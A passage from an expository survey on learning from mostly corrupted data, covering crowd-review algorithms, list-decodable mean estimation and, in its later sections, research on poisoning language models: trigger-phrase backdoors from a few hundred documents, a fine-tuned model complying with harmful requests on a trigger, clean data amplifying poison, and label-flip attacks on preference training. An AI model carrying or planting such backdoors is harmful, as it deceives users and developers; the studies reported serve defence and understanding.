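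1. Label a small set of items carefully and learn a first rule that errs on at most 5 percent of items. This takes roughly a fifth as many examples as learning to 1 percent directly.
2. Find items that the first rule probably gets wrong, label them carefully, and mix them equally with items it gets right. Learn a second rule that errs on at most 5 percent of this mixture.
3. Learn a third rule, equally accurate, on items where the first two disagree.
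4. Classify new items by a majority vote of the three rules. The vote is wrong on at most 3(0.05)² − 2(0.05)³ of them, or about 0.7 percent.

The first rule is right about most items, so the second step has to search through many to find ones it gets wrong. For each item, the algorithm asks one reviewer at a time and drops the item as soon as most answers agree with the first rule. If 70 percent of answers are correct, dropping an item that the rule gets right takes 2.5 answers on average. An item that the rule gets wrong is kept with probability at least 4/7.

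The search can go wrong on items where agreement is weak, so the algorithm first measures agreement on a random batch. If it finds an item with weak agreement, it verifies that item, removes the reviewers who got it wrong, and restarts. If it finds none, such items are probably too rare to matter.

For fixed α and p and small enough ε, the total number of labels is a constant multiple of what a learner with perfect labels would need, and the number of verified answers is constant. When good reviewers are always correct, the numbers of labels per item and verified answers are both proportional to 1/α. Zeng and Shen point out that their version still works when 80 percent of the reviewers are adversarial.

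### How accurate the good reviewers must be

Each test also removes some good reviewers, so it helps only if bad reviewers are removed at a higher rate. Zeng and Shen guarantee this by requiring p, the error rate of good reviewers, to be below α/16, where α is the fraction of reviewers who are good. With α = 0.2, good reviewers must err on less than 1.25 percent of items, and with α = 0.05, on less than about 0.3 percent. Human reviewers will often err more than this. The annotators that Chew and colleagues studied erred on roughly 6 percent of even the unambiguous items. At that rate the condition holds only if more than 96 percent of reviewers are good, and a simple majority vote would then be enough.

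Much of this strictness comes from the choice of cut-off. In the example with α = 0.2, a sample that is accurate to 2.5 percentage points would justify a cut-off of about 83 percent instead of 95. Each test would then remove at least 15 percent of the reviewers, and six verified answers would be enough instead of 40. Tests would help as long as p stayed below about 12 percent. (For larger α, the stricter cut-off has another purpose, because the search for the first rule's mistakes relies on strong majorities.)

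Shared mistakes do more damage here than when the analyst only counts patterns, because removal is permanent. Suppose good reviewers make up 20 percent of the pool, and 70 percent of them get a misleading item wrong while all the bad reviewers get it right. Agreement is then 86 percent, so the algorithm verifies the item and removes most of the good reviewers, whose share of the pool falls to 7 percent.

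Awasthi and colleagues consider good reviewers who each follow a fixed, slightly wrong rule. If they all follow the same one, adding more of them cannot reveal the true rule, and the task becomes *agnostic learning*, a notoriously hard problem. The analyst can still identify the good reviewers if they are a majority and clearly more accurate than the rest. Suppose good reviewers err on at most 5 percent of items and bad ones on at least 20 percent. Two good reviewers then disagree on at most 10 percent of items, while a good and a bad one disagree on at least 15 percent. The analyst can therefore link reviewers who disagree on at most 10 percent of items and keep the largest linked group.

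### Asking reviewers to compare items

Comparing two items is often easier than labeling one. In an example from Zeng and Shen, deciding whether a patient needs intensive care takes a specialist, but a medical resident may be able to tell which of two patients is sicker. Comparisons help when the unknown rule scores each item and labels it true if the score exceeds some cut-off.

The analyst uses the comparisons to sort the items by score, then uses binary search to find where the labels switch. With 1,000 items, sorting takes about 11,000 comparisons on average, but the search needs labels for only about ten items. The analyst sends each comparison and each request for a label to many reviewers.

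*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd with Pairwise Comparisons* (2022), an earlier paper by Zeng and Shen, introduced this approach for crowds in which most reviewers are good. Their later version also applies the agreement threshold to comparisons. When too few reviewers agree on which of two items ranks higher, a trusted source gives the correct answer and the analyst removes everyone who got it wrong. The condition on p must then hold for both the reviewers who label items and those who compare them.

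With comparisons, the number of labels grows with the logarithm of d/ε instead of in proportion to d/ε, where d is the VC dimension of the possible rules. Comparisons replace most of the hard questions with easier ones, but in general they cannot reduce the total number of questions, which must still grow in proportion to d + 1/ε.

### When workers can check each other's answers

A malicious majority is much less of an obstacle when anyone can recognise a correct answer. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (Augustine, Hillebrandt and colleagues, 2026) studies large computations that a supervisor divides into tasks for untrusted workers. Some tasks need the results of others. Any fixed share of the workers below 100 percent may be malicious and collude, but the supervisor and the computers that supply the input and collect the final result are reliable. The crucial assumption is that honest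 workers can check a result with much less work than it takes to compute it. Sorting and matrix multiplication can be divided into tasks of this kind.

If results are easy to check, each task needs only one honest worker, because other honest workers will recognise the correct result and ignore the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks and 80 percent of the workers are malicious. If the supervisor assigns 52 random workers to each task, the probability that at least one task gets no honest worker is below 1 percent. However, about ten honest workers would then do the same computation for each task.

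Augustine and colleagues avoid the repetition by assigning the workers one after another. Each worker first checks the results of recent workers on the same task and computes the task only if none of those results is correct. The whole computation succeeds with high probability, and on average only slightly more than one honest worker computes each task. The guarantees of an earlier scheme by some of the same researchers held only when a much smaller share of workers was malicious, below 1 percent when each task depends on up to two others.

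When answers are easy to check, an analyst has in effect an unlimited supply of verified answers. But nobody can check whether students like a lamp by inspecting the label "true", so an analyst with few verified answers has to use them to judge reviewers or whole labellings. Augustine and colleagues leave open how to handle computations where only some tasks are easy to check.

### Comparison with one-off reviewers

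To remove bad reviewers, the analyst must choose test items after seeing where people disagree, and then ask the reviewers about those items. The analyst can do neither with an existing survey in which each customer rated three random products, which is the kind of data Meister and Valiant designed their method for.

With α = 0.2 and p = 0.01, Meister and Valiant's method needs only three items per reviewer, but the fast algorithm may need up to 2.3 million verified answers for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Testing reviewers takes at most 40 verified answers, though each reviewer may have to answer all 40 test items before labeling anything new. However, good reviewers can be far less accurate under Meister and Valiant's method.

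The removal argument also works when the labels follow no rule. An analyst with enough reviewers can apply it to n arbitrary items by collecting thousands of reviews of each and verifying an item whenever agreement is too low. With high probability, this recovers every label exactly, including the labels of a few false items among thousands of true ones, which one-off reviews can leave undetermined. The number of reviews needed per item grows with the logarithm of n.

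Bad reviewers can also learn from repeated tests. Both papers on learning from crowds assume that a reviewer's answer to an item does not depend on which other items the analyst has asked about. Without this assumption, colluders could exploit the tests in the same way as golden questions. An analyst can prevent this by having every member of a fixed panel label each item before the analyst decides whether to verify it.

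## Estimating from data that is mostly corrupted

The same difficulty arises with data other than labels. Suppose the company in the student survey has records of what each of m customers spends on each of d products, and wants to know the average for students. Each customer is one data point of d numbers. A share α of the points come from students, and the rest may be anything. The ordinary average is useless here because one false record can shift it by any amount. Charikar and colleagues developed a general method for such problems that works even when α is far below one half.

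### Two definitions of success

In the list-decodable model, an algorithm receives only the m untrusted data points. A problem is *(L, ε) list-decodably solvable* if an efficient algorithm can return a list of at most L answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. Here ε is a distance, not a share of items. Ideally L is about 1/α.

In the semi-verified model, the algorithm also receives k verified data points, which are known to come from the distribution of interest, and it must return a single answer.

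A verified data point is less informative than a verified answer about an item, which gives the exact truth about that item, because the data point records only one real student, who may be far from average. If each of d = 10,000 spending figures has a standard deviation of σ among students, a typical student is about 100σ from the average. The company would need about 10,000 verified students to estimate the average to within σ from them alone.

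### Converting one model into the other

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use verified points to choose from a list of candidate means when the good data are Gaussian (bell-shaped in every direction) with standard deviation σ. For every two candidates at least 4ε apart, the analyst projects the verified points onto the line through both candidates and averages the projections. The candidate closer to that average wins. The analyst returns any candidate that wins all its comparisons.

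A candidate within ε of the truth loses a given comparison with probability at most e^(−kε²/2σ²). By the union bound, it wins them all with probability at least 1 − δ if

k ≥ 2σ² ln(L/δ)/ε².

Any other unbeaten candidate is within 4ε of this one, and so within 5ε of the truth. For any d, 14 verified points are enough when there are ten candidates, ε = σ and δ = 0.01. The plain average of 14 students would be about 27σ from the truth when d = 10,000.

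The number of verified points needed grows with the logarithm of L, as it does for candidate labellings. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (2026) uses a similar step to pick an accurate classification rule from a list.

An analyst without verified points can guess them by picking k untrusted points at random, treating them as verified, and recording the resulting answer. If a fraction α of the data is genuine, all k points are genuine with probability α^k. With α = 0.1 and k = 3, an average of one in 1,000 random triples is entirely genuine. The probability of drawing at least one such triple is 63 percent after 1,000 draws and 99 percent after 4,603. In general, a method that needs k verified points gives a list of about (1/α)^k answers when the points are guessed.

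Converting back and forth wastes verified points. Choosing from (1/α)^k answers takes about k ln(1/α) verified points, ignoring other factors, or 2.3 times the original k when α = 0.1. Guessing takes fewer tries when the labels are true/false, because k verified answers have only 2ᵏ possible combinations. For k = 3, an analyst can try all eight, however small α is.

### What the good data must satisfy

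A short list is possible if the average of the good data is *stable*, meaning that no large part of the good data has a very different average. Charikar and colleagues explain why with a simple but extremely slow procedure:

1. Find a set of at least αm data points in which every subset of at least α²m/2 points has an average within ε of the average of the whole set.
2. Keep the set if it shares at most α²m/2 points with each set kept so far.
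3. Repeat until no such set remains, then list the averages of the sets.

With α = 0.1, each set contains at least 10 percent of the data, and any two share at most 0.5 percent. Twenty sets would add up to at least 200 percent, and the overlaps between their 190 pairs would total at most 95 percent. The sets would then cover at least 105 percent of the data, which is impossible, so there must be fewer than 20. In general, the list has at most 2/α entries.

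If the students' data are stable, the procedure either keeps the students' points as a set or has already kept a set that shares more than α²m/2 points with them. In the second case, the average of the shared points is within ε of both the students' average and the kept set's average, so those two averages are within 2ε of each other. Either way, the list contains an entry within 2ε of the students' average whatever the bad data are, although bad data can add false entries to the list.

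The good data are stable if they do not vary too much in any direction. Let S be their standard deviation in the direction where they vary most. The average of any subset containing a fraction α/2 of the good points is within S√(2/α) of the average of all the good points, or about 4.5S for α = 0.1. This is why the error bounds below contain the factor 1/√α.

A few good but extreme points can make S large. Charikar and colleagues prove that if there are at least d good points, then with high probability some subset containing at least half of them has a spread of no more than about 4.9σ around the true average in every direction, where σ is the largest standard deviation of the underlying distribution. The analysis can treat the good points outside this subset as bad.

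Recovering labels requires no such geometry. Meister and Valiant allow any of the 2ⁿ labellings, so students' opinion of the lamp need not reveal anything about their opinion of the clock. Meister and Valiant instead require good reviewers to report the same underlying labels, with independent errors. Students' spending, by contrast, may differ for reasons other than error, so an algorithm needs some limit on those differences to identify the students as a group. Each spending record also covers all d products, whereas customers in the original survey rated only two or three.

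### An algorithm that gives each point its own answer

The practical version replaces the search for stable sets with an optimisation problem that can be solved in polynomial time. For each data point i, a loss function fᵢ(w) measures how badly a parameter w fits that point. For estimating an average, w is a possible average and the loss is its squared distance from the point. Other losses cover tasks such as linear regression.

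The usual approach looks for one w that minimises the total loss, which lets a single bad point pull the answer anywhere. Charikar and colleagues give each point its own parameter instead:

1. Give every data point a weight of 1.
2. Choose a parameter wᵢ for each point, and an ellipse centred at the origin that contains all of these parameters. Make the weighted sum of the losses fᵢ(wᵢ), plus a penalty proportional to the size of the ellipse, as small as possible. The size is the sum of the squares of the ellipse's half-axes.
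3. If the size is at most 6R²/α, stop. Here R is the largest distance from the origin that the analyst considers possible for the true parameter.
4. Otherwise, find a substitute parameter for each point. The substitute must be a weighted average of the parameters of at least αm/2 points, and should fit the point as well as possible.
5. Reduce each point's weight according to how much worse the substitute fits than the point's own parameter. The point with the largest difference gets a weight of zero. Return to step 2.

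Without the penalty, every parameter would match its own data point. The penalty draws the parameters together. A bad point can then affect a student's parameter only by changing the shape of the ellipse.

To stretch the ellipse far, a bad point has to pull its own parameter to a place where few others are. For example, if a fake customer claims to spend a million dollars on lamps, no average over many customers' parameters comes close to fitting the record, so it loses its weight. Good points resemble many others, so such averages fit them nearly as well as their own parameters do. Whenever the ellipse is too large, the fraction of their weight that the good points lose is at most half the fraction that the whole dataset loses. The good points therefore keep at least half of their weight until the end. Each pass eliminates at least one point, so the algorithm must stop.

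A group of fakes as large as the student group can pass this test. The algorithm isn't designed to eliminate such a group, and the ellipse can extend towards both groups.

The final ellipse contains a parameter whose average loss on new good data exceeds the minimum by at most 18SR/√α. For other losses, S measures how much the gradients of the good points' losses vary. The ellipse is much smaller than the ball of all parameters within R of the origin, whose size by the same measure is dR². With α = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the ellipse's size is at most 60R², compared with 10,000R² for the ball, so the ellipse can be long in only a few directions.

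For some tasks, such as fitting a standard family of probability distributions, a single verified point is then enough to choose a good parameter. The analyst picks the parameter in the ellipse that best fits the verified point. The point is noisy, but most of the noise lies in directions where the ellipse is thin, so the noise has little effect on the choice.

When estimating an average, the algorithm can also produce a short list without using any verified points. Most of the students' parameters end up close to the true average. The analyst divides all the parameters into clusters and runs the algorithm again on each cluster, with a smaller R. Each round halves the possible distance from the truth, until the clusters are about as small as the noise allows. A single division might split the students between two clusters, so each round tries several random divisions and keeps, for each point,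 a parameter roughly equal to those from most of the divisions.

### How accurate the candidates are

Suppose that the good data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, and that there are at least d/α data points. Charikar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm returns O(1/α) candidates, at least one of which is within

O(σ√(log(2/α)/α))

of the true average. For α = 0.1 this is 5.5σ times a constant. It does not depend on d, whereas a typical student's distance from the average grows as √d. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

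If students, retirees and parents each make up at least a share α of the customers, the same list contains a candidate for each group's average. When the groups' averages are more than about σ/√α apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm can assign most customers to the right group. For groups of similar size, this required separation nearly matched that of the best efficient methods of the time, even though those methods assumed that few or none of the points were fake.

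Charikar and colleagues also prove a limit on accuracy, which holds even if the good data are Gaussian and the supply of data is unlimited. Suppose the analyst knows only that their standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. A list of at most 2^(d−1) candidates then misses the true average, with probability at least one half, by

(σ/4) × ln(1/α)/√(1 + ln(1/α))

or more. For α = 0.1 this is 0.32σ.

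In the proof, the whole dataset forms one Gaussian cloud centred at zero. A slightly narrower cloud that makes up a share α of the data could be hidden inside it, centred anywhere within a certain distance of zero. In d dimensions, at least 2^d of these possible centres are far enough apart to need separate candidates, so a list half that long misses at least half of them.

Any semi-verified method needs at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) verified points to achieve an error below 0.32σ at least half the time. This follows from the conversion from verified points to guesses. With d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, the minimum is about 3,010 verified points.

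### Where the untrusted data do not help

The general bound can be too weak to guarantee that the algorithm learns anything. In linear classification, for example, each good point has a true/false label that depends on which side of an unknown plane it lies on. A common way to learn the plane is to minimise the logistic loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions. With S = R = 1 and α = 0.1, the bound allows an excess loss of 57, but the parameter w = 0, which gives both labels a probability of one half whatever the data, has a loss of only ln 2, or about 0.69.

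For classification, *Personalized Prediction By Learning Halfspace Reference Classes Under Well-Behaved Distribution* (2025) defines a *robust list learning* algorithm as one that returns a list of classifiers, at least one of which matches the true rule on a 1 − ε fraction of the good data. The list's length may grow polynomially with d, 1/α and 1/ε. The definition assumes the good labels are always correct.

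Even for averages, the untrusted data are useful only if the good data satisfy a suitable condition. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study datasets in which each point has its own known probability of being corrupt. Semi-verified learning is the special case where this probability is 0 for k points and close to 1 for the rest. If the analyst knows only that good points lie within a distance B of the origin, the best possible squared error is, up to a constant factor, the minimum over t of

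B² × (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points whose probability of corruption is at most t. To achieve it, the analyst can choose the best t and average those points alone. With α = 0.1, including the untrusted points means setting t = 0.9, which makes the second term 0.81. Two verified points alone give 1/2. The analyst may as well discard all the untrusted data.

This is consistent with the results for averages above. Good data that satisfy only this condition could vary along a single line, with a standard deviation as large as B. In that case, an error of several standard deviations is no better than a blind guess. Untrusted data help when good points are far from their average mainly because they vary a little in each of many directions, as with 10,000 spending figures. For Gaussian data, Chaudhuri and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on the squared error that differ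 by a factor of √d, and they leave open whether this gap can be closed.

### Longer lists and smaller errors

Researchers first improved on the 2017 results by assuming more about the good data or by speeding up the algorithms. If the good data are Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ in every direction, later algorithms reduce the error to about σ√log(1/α), still with O(1/α) candidates. For α = 0.001, ignoring constants, the error falls from 87σ to 2.6σ. By 2022, list-decoding methods could cluster mixtures of groups in almost linear time. Other researchers extended the approach to estimating covariances and to linear regression. *List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (2025) describes a regression method that runs a randomised procedure about 1/α times and clusters the answers, leaving O(1/α) candidates.

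None of these methods could make the error arbitrarily small. For Gaussian data, an error of about σ√log(1/α) is the best possible if the length of the list is at most polynomial in 1/α. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues proved that longer lists remove this barrier. With σ = 1, a list of

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/ε²))

candidates is enough to include one within ε of the true average, for any ε up to about √log(1/α). The length does not depend on d.

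In their proof, a candidate is *consistent* if the data could contain a Gaussian cloud around it that makes up a share α of all the points. They assign every point to the nearest candidate. If the candidates are far apart, at least half of each cloud lies in its own candidate's region. Each region then contains at least a share α/2 of the data, so there can be at most 2/α candidates. If the candidates are closer, their clouds overlap and less of each cloud lies in its own region. Chen and colleagues show that if there are too many candidates, these smaller shares still add up to more than all the data.

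They also show that lists this long are necessary in the worst case, up to the constant in the exponent. In their construction, each possible average lies along its own dimension, so d must be at least the number of candidates. For α = 0.1, the construction requires more than 100 candidates when ε = 0.5, about 27,000 when ε = 0.25, and more than 10¹⁷ when ε = 0.1.

This is consistent with the earlier lower bound, under which the list must grow exponentially with d once the error is below 0.32σ. That bound relies on hiding a slightly narrower cloud inside a wider one. Chen and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the analyst knows the exact width of the good cloud in every direction.

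The number of verified points needed to choose from the list depends only on the logarithm of L, so it is proportional to log²(1/α)/ε⁴. Halving the error takes 16 times as many verified points. Averaging verified points alone takes about d/ε², so the list saves verified points only when d is larger than about log²(1/α)/ε². For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that threshold is about 530, ignoring constants.

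Computing the list is far more expensive. The algorithm first finds a small set of directions that nearly contains the true average, then searches a fine grid in those directions for points around which a share α of the data looks Gaussian. Its running time is

d^(C log²(1/α)/ε²) + exp(exp(Õ(log²(1/α)/ε²))),

where C is a constant. For fixed α and ε, this is polynomial in d. But with α = ε = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the first term alone exceeds 10²⁰⁰⁰ even if C is only 1.

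Short, less accurate lists are useful as a step in other algorithms, sometimes without any verified data. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) considers a more restricted kind of corruption that allows a single answer. Its algorithm first uses a method that tolerates a corrupted majority to produce a list of candidate averages. It then estimates the average along the line through each pair of candidates and uses the results to select a nearly optimal one.

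Other algorithms can work with the whole list. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) gives a method for learning to tell positive examples from negative ones, using only positive examples and unlabelled samples from a distribution that roughly covers the real data. If heavy corruption leaves several candidates for that distribution, the method can use a short list of them, as long as at least one is suitable.

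## What the guarantees do and do not say about data poisoning

Charikar and colleagues hoped that guarantees like theirs would lead to provably secure learning systems, which perform well even if an adversary controls some of the training data. Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change what a model learns. How well the guarantees protect against it depends on how much of the data the attacker controls and what the attacker wants.

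*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes untargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general, from targeted attacks, which make it misclassify specific inputs. A third kind, the backdoor, changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a hidden trigger. In the student survey, a vandal who submits random opinions is making an untargeted attack, and a firm that wants students to appear to like its lamp is making a targeted one. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out that targeted attacks are harder to detect because they barely reduce overall accuracy.

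A guarantee against one aim may therefore be of little use against another. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes bounds on the damage that poisoning can do, and it measures that damage differently for each aim. For untargeted attacks it bounds the model's average loss, and for targeted attacks it bounds the share of inputs on which the output falls outside a set of safe answers.

Meister and Valiant's guarantee allows for an unusually large share of malicious data. It holds even when bad reviewers write nearly all the reviews, as long as everyone scores enough items. But it limits only the share of wrong labels, and the attacker may be able to influence which labels are wrong.

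### One hundred chosen errors

Suppose the company sells 10,000 products and sets ε = 0.01. A method that mislabels 100 products meets this standard, even if those are the 100 that a rival wanted to damage.

Bad reviewers can choose which items to mislabel. Suppose each reviewer scores two items, and a fraction α = 0.3 of reviewers are good and never err. The bad reviewers label 9,900 items correctly and always mislabel the other 100, their targets. On every pair that includes a target, the true pattern makes up 30 percent of the reviews and the false one 70 percent, so both pass the 25 percent cut-off. The constraints then leave two labellings, the true one and one that is wrong about all 100 targets.

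The bad reviewers in this example report 99 percent of their labels correctly, and only about 1.4 percent of all reviews contain a false label. Choosing the more popular labelling would favour the false one. Distinguishing the true labelling from the false one requires a verified answer about a target, and the table gives the probability that random verified answers include no target.

| Number of targets | 50 verified answers | 459 verified answers | 1,375 verified answers |
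|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 95% | 63% | 25% |
| 1 | 99.5% | 96% | 87% |

With δ = 0.01, 459 answers are enough to certify a single guess, and 1,375 are enough to choose among all the labellings that can remain when r = 2. An attacker with 100 targets therefore succeeds mainly when the company verifies few products. But if a firm cares only about its own lamp, even the larger sample will usually not include that lamp. The company then has no basis for choosing between two labellings that differ only on the lamp, and either choice satisfies the guarantee.

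In this example, the company might notice that reviewers disagree only about the targets. The bad reviewers can prevent this by adding errors elsewhere, so that for each of the 10,000 items, 35 percent of reviewers give the wrong label, while the same two labellings remain. The bad reviewers would then be wrong half the time, which makes them easier to catch with questions whose answers the company knows.

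The company could defeat the attack with one well-chosen verified answer, because it can work out both labellings and verify an item on which they differ. It can also verify important products more often. The bounds from counting labellings hold for any fixed sampling probabilities, but they then limit the error weighted by those probabilities. If half of the draws go to 100 sensitive products, each has a weight of 0.005, so ε = 0.01 allows at most two of them to be wrong, but up to 198 of the other 9,900 labels may be wrong.

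This requires knowing in advance which items an attacker would choose. For a trained classifier, even measuring how exposed a single prediction is can be hard. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change only the training labels. It proves that measuring a dataset's robustness to such an attack on one test input is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, and computes upper and lower bounds instead.

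### Attacks that need very little data

An attacker with a narrow aim may not need a large share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. The documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

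The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of their training data. The researchers measured the effect by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 indicates noticeably degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 in all the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

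The good fraction here is close to 1 in the whole dataset but zero among the documents that contain the trigger, so the clean data contain no examples of how to respond to it. In the review problem, random assignment ensures that good reviewers cover every set of items. A poisoner avoids that coverage by inventing a new trigger. Measuring the error rate on ordinary text will not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger.

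The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they included a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

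These experiments do not establish that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training persist through realistic safety training, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. They also studied only simple behaviours, and more complex ones might require more poisoned data.

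### Clean data can strengthen the poison

Clean data can even help an attack succeed. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user named Michael. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But a copy trained on these lists and 100,000 more that the original model had written for other users answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael, and never to prompts that mentioned other names.

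Longer training was not the cause. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps produced no German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent German.

The effect also occurred in other settings:

| Poisoned data | What the researchers measured | Poison alone | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a German-speaking model | Answers in German to prompts that mention Michael | 0% | 72% |
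| Examples of cheating on tasks, with a prompt that asks for it | Misaligned answers under that prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | Other digits with the patch misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The model in the second row gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time before any training. In the third row, the clean data were the digits 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding the same number of correctly labelled images of other digits lowered the misreading rate to 6.2 percent, so the clean data had to resemble the poison.

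Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the task of continuing a sequence always appears with the name Michael, so training can link German to either one. It tends to link German to the task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for the German.

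They illustrate the idea with a regression model. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the share of the trait that the model shows in conversation is

1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC)).

Here q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1, while a and b measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and b = 1,500, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmits about 3 percent of the trait. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises this to 76 percent. If the clean examples are unrelated to the poisoned task (q = 0), the figure stays at 3 percent.

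The formula cannot explain how a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. The experiments also used only small language models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and poisoned data that the researchers constructed themselves.

Nothing similar can happen in Meister and Valiant's method, where adding good reviewers can only raise the expected share of the true pattern. For neural networks, the experiments suggest that the share of poisoned data is a poor measure of the danger, and that a developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone may conclude that it is harmless. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the lists, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Developers might therefore reduce the risk by removing features that identify the source of each example, but the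 researchers have not tested this as a defence.

### Attacks on human preference data

Developers also train language models on human judgements of which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make preferred answers more likely. An attacker can corrupt this data by flipping labels so that the worse answer is marked as preferred.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse an attacker who wants training to end at a chosen target model. They study a simplified class of models, called log-linear, in which each flipped label changes the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the model's parameters, by a fixed vector. This vector stays the same throughout training. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose vectors add up to cancel the gradient g that the clean data would produce at the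 target. Since each vector has a length of at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, the attack takes at least

‖g‖/(2β)

flips. Finding the smallest successful set is computationally hard in general, but the researchers give two practical methods. They also derive conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed.

The gradient g is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling the dataset with similar comparisons roughly doubles the number of flips needed to reach the same target. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result with the same scaling for attackers who add new comparisons. This seems to contradict the near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found, probably because the attacks have different aims. Changing a model's preferences in general requires outweighing all the clean data about them, while a backdoor concerns inputs that the clean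 data don't cover.

In experiments on real preference data, the researchers flipped the labels on 7 of 50 comparisons, or 10 of 401, and used the result as the target. Their methods could then recover those flips. These tests confirm that an attacker can find a small attack when one exists, but not that flipping 2.5 percent of the labels is usually enough to reach any target the attacker chooses.

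Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) also studied defences. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, they assume that the defender has no trusted data and knows only an upper limit K on the number of flips. The defender cannot tell which labels are false, but can calculate how much flipping each one would change the gradient. Their simplest method removes the K comparisons whose flips would change it most, whether or not anyone has flipped them. For log-linear models, they prove a limit on how far any attack with at most K flips can move the trained model from the one that clean data would produce.

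The experiments used 160,000 comparisons with 30 percent of the labels flipped, which the paper calls a severe stress test and not an estimate of what happens in practice. When the attacker flipped the most influential comparisons, removing them reduced the divergence from the clean model from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker aimed at a specific target model, the best method reduced the divergence by only 9 percent, from 0.1296 for ordinary training with the same penalty on large changes to 0.1176. So the defence was much more effective when the attacker flipped the comparisons that it removes.

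The defence also discards honest data when it removes K comparisons, and with smaller attacks this loss can outweigh the benefit. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies.

Even at 30 percent corruption, most labels are correct. If most were corrupted, the defender would need trusted data, as in the review problem. But Meister and Valiant's method needs many reviews of the same sets of items, whereas each comparison in these datasets has a single recorded winner.

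### Small trusted sets against heavy corruption

Machine learning researchers have long used small trusted datasets to compensate for unreliable ones. A recent example is *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026), which trains a classifier on a large set of noisy labels and a much smaller clean set. The classifier's main output trains on corrected labels, and a second output predicts the noisy label. This correction presumably depends on errors that follow a pattern visible in the clean examples, but Meister and Valiant's bad reviewers need not follow one.

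The experiments closest to the theory come from *federated learning*, in which many clients train a shared model without revealing their data. In each round, every client trains the model on its own data and sends an update to a central server, which combines the updates. Malicious clients can send anything. An earlier method, FLTrust, computes its own update from a small clean dataset at the server and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction.

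In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025), the server calculates the loss of each client's model on its own trusted data, divides the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and the method needs only one honest client. In tests with ten clients on three image datasets, it outperformed several standard ways of combining updates.

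The argument is easiest to follow when the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on the trusted data. Suppose this loss differs from the true loss by at most γ for every model. The chosen model does at least as well on the trusted data as any honest client's model, so its true loss is at most 2γ higher, even if a malicious client submitted it. This resembles using verified answers to choose from a list of candidates, where the clients supply the list.

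The trusted data do not always have to match the clients' data. In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) gave the server only 900 examples, which it used both to filter out suspicious updates and to train the model further. In one experiment, the clients had 108,000 images of handwritten letters and digits, while the server had computer-generated characters in a cursive font. In the other, the clients had 50,000 photographs in ten classes, while the server's photographs came from a different source and included no frogs. In some cases, this method substantially improved accuracy even when more than half of the clients were malicious.

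The table compares the assumptions behind these methods.

| | Corruption tolerated | Trusted data | Do the trusted data represent the target? | Attackers covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meister and Valiant | Any share of reviewers below 1 − 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ | k random verified answers | Yes | Any, including colluders |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | All clients but one | Server's dataset | Yes | Clients who act independently |
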